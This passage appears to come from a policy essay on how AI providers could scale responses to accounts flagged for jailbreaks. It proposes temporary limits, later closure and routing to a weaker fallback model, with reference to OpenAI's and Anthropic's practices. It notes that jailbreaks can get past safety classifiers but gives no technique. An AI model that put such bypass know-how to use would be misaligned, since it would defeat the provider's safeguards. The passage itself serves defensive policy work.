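The severity of the response should also depend on how certain the provider is. In the example with 1,000 accounts, it could temporarily limit all of the roughly 93 that the first review flags, and permanently close only the roughly 42 that the second confirms. About 46 innocent people would have limited accounts for a few days instead of losing them.

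OpenAI's terms for biology research already contain similar steps. The company can ask for more documents, add conditions, suspend or end access, and take legal action. But it chooses among them at its "sole discretion", so a member can't predict which conduct will lead to which step. A published scale would be more useful to discoverers, who could see that they won't lose their accounts for reporting a jailbreak.

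The strongest objection is that an abuser can do harm while the provider reviews the case. An account can send thousands of requests in a few days, and asking its owner for an explanation warns them to hurry or move to another account. Limiting the account to safe subjects may not work either, because the jailbreak has already gotten past the classifiers that would enforce the limit.

A provider could move the whole account to a weaker model until the review ends. OpenAI already sends some risky individual requests to a fallback model, and Anthropic sends requests for several kinds of security work from Fable to its Opus models. An abuser should get less out of the weaker model even if the jailbreak worked on it. An innocent user could carry on with most of their work, though not as well.

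This answers only part of the objection. The provider can't take back anything the model produced before it noticed the account, and a weaker model may still be good enough for fraud or harassment. A fast review reduces the remaining risk and the harm to innocent users. Anthropic aims to decide Defense Access applications within two days, so a similar target for suspended accounts may be realistic. But its Red Team Access reviews were taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand, and a provider that flags thousands of accounts at once could easily build up a similar backlog.
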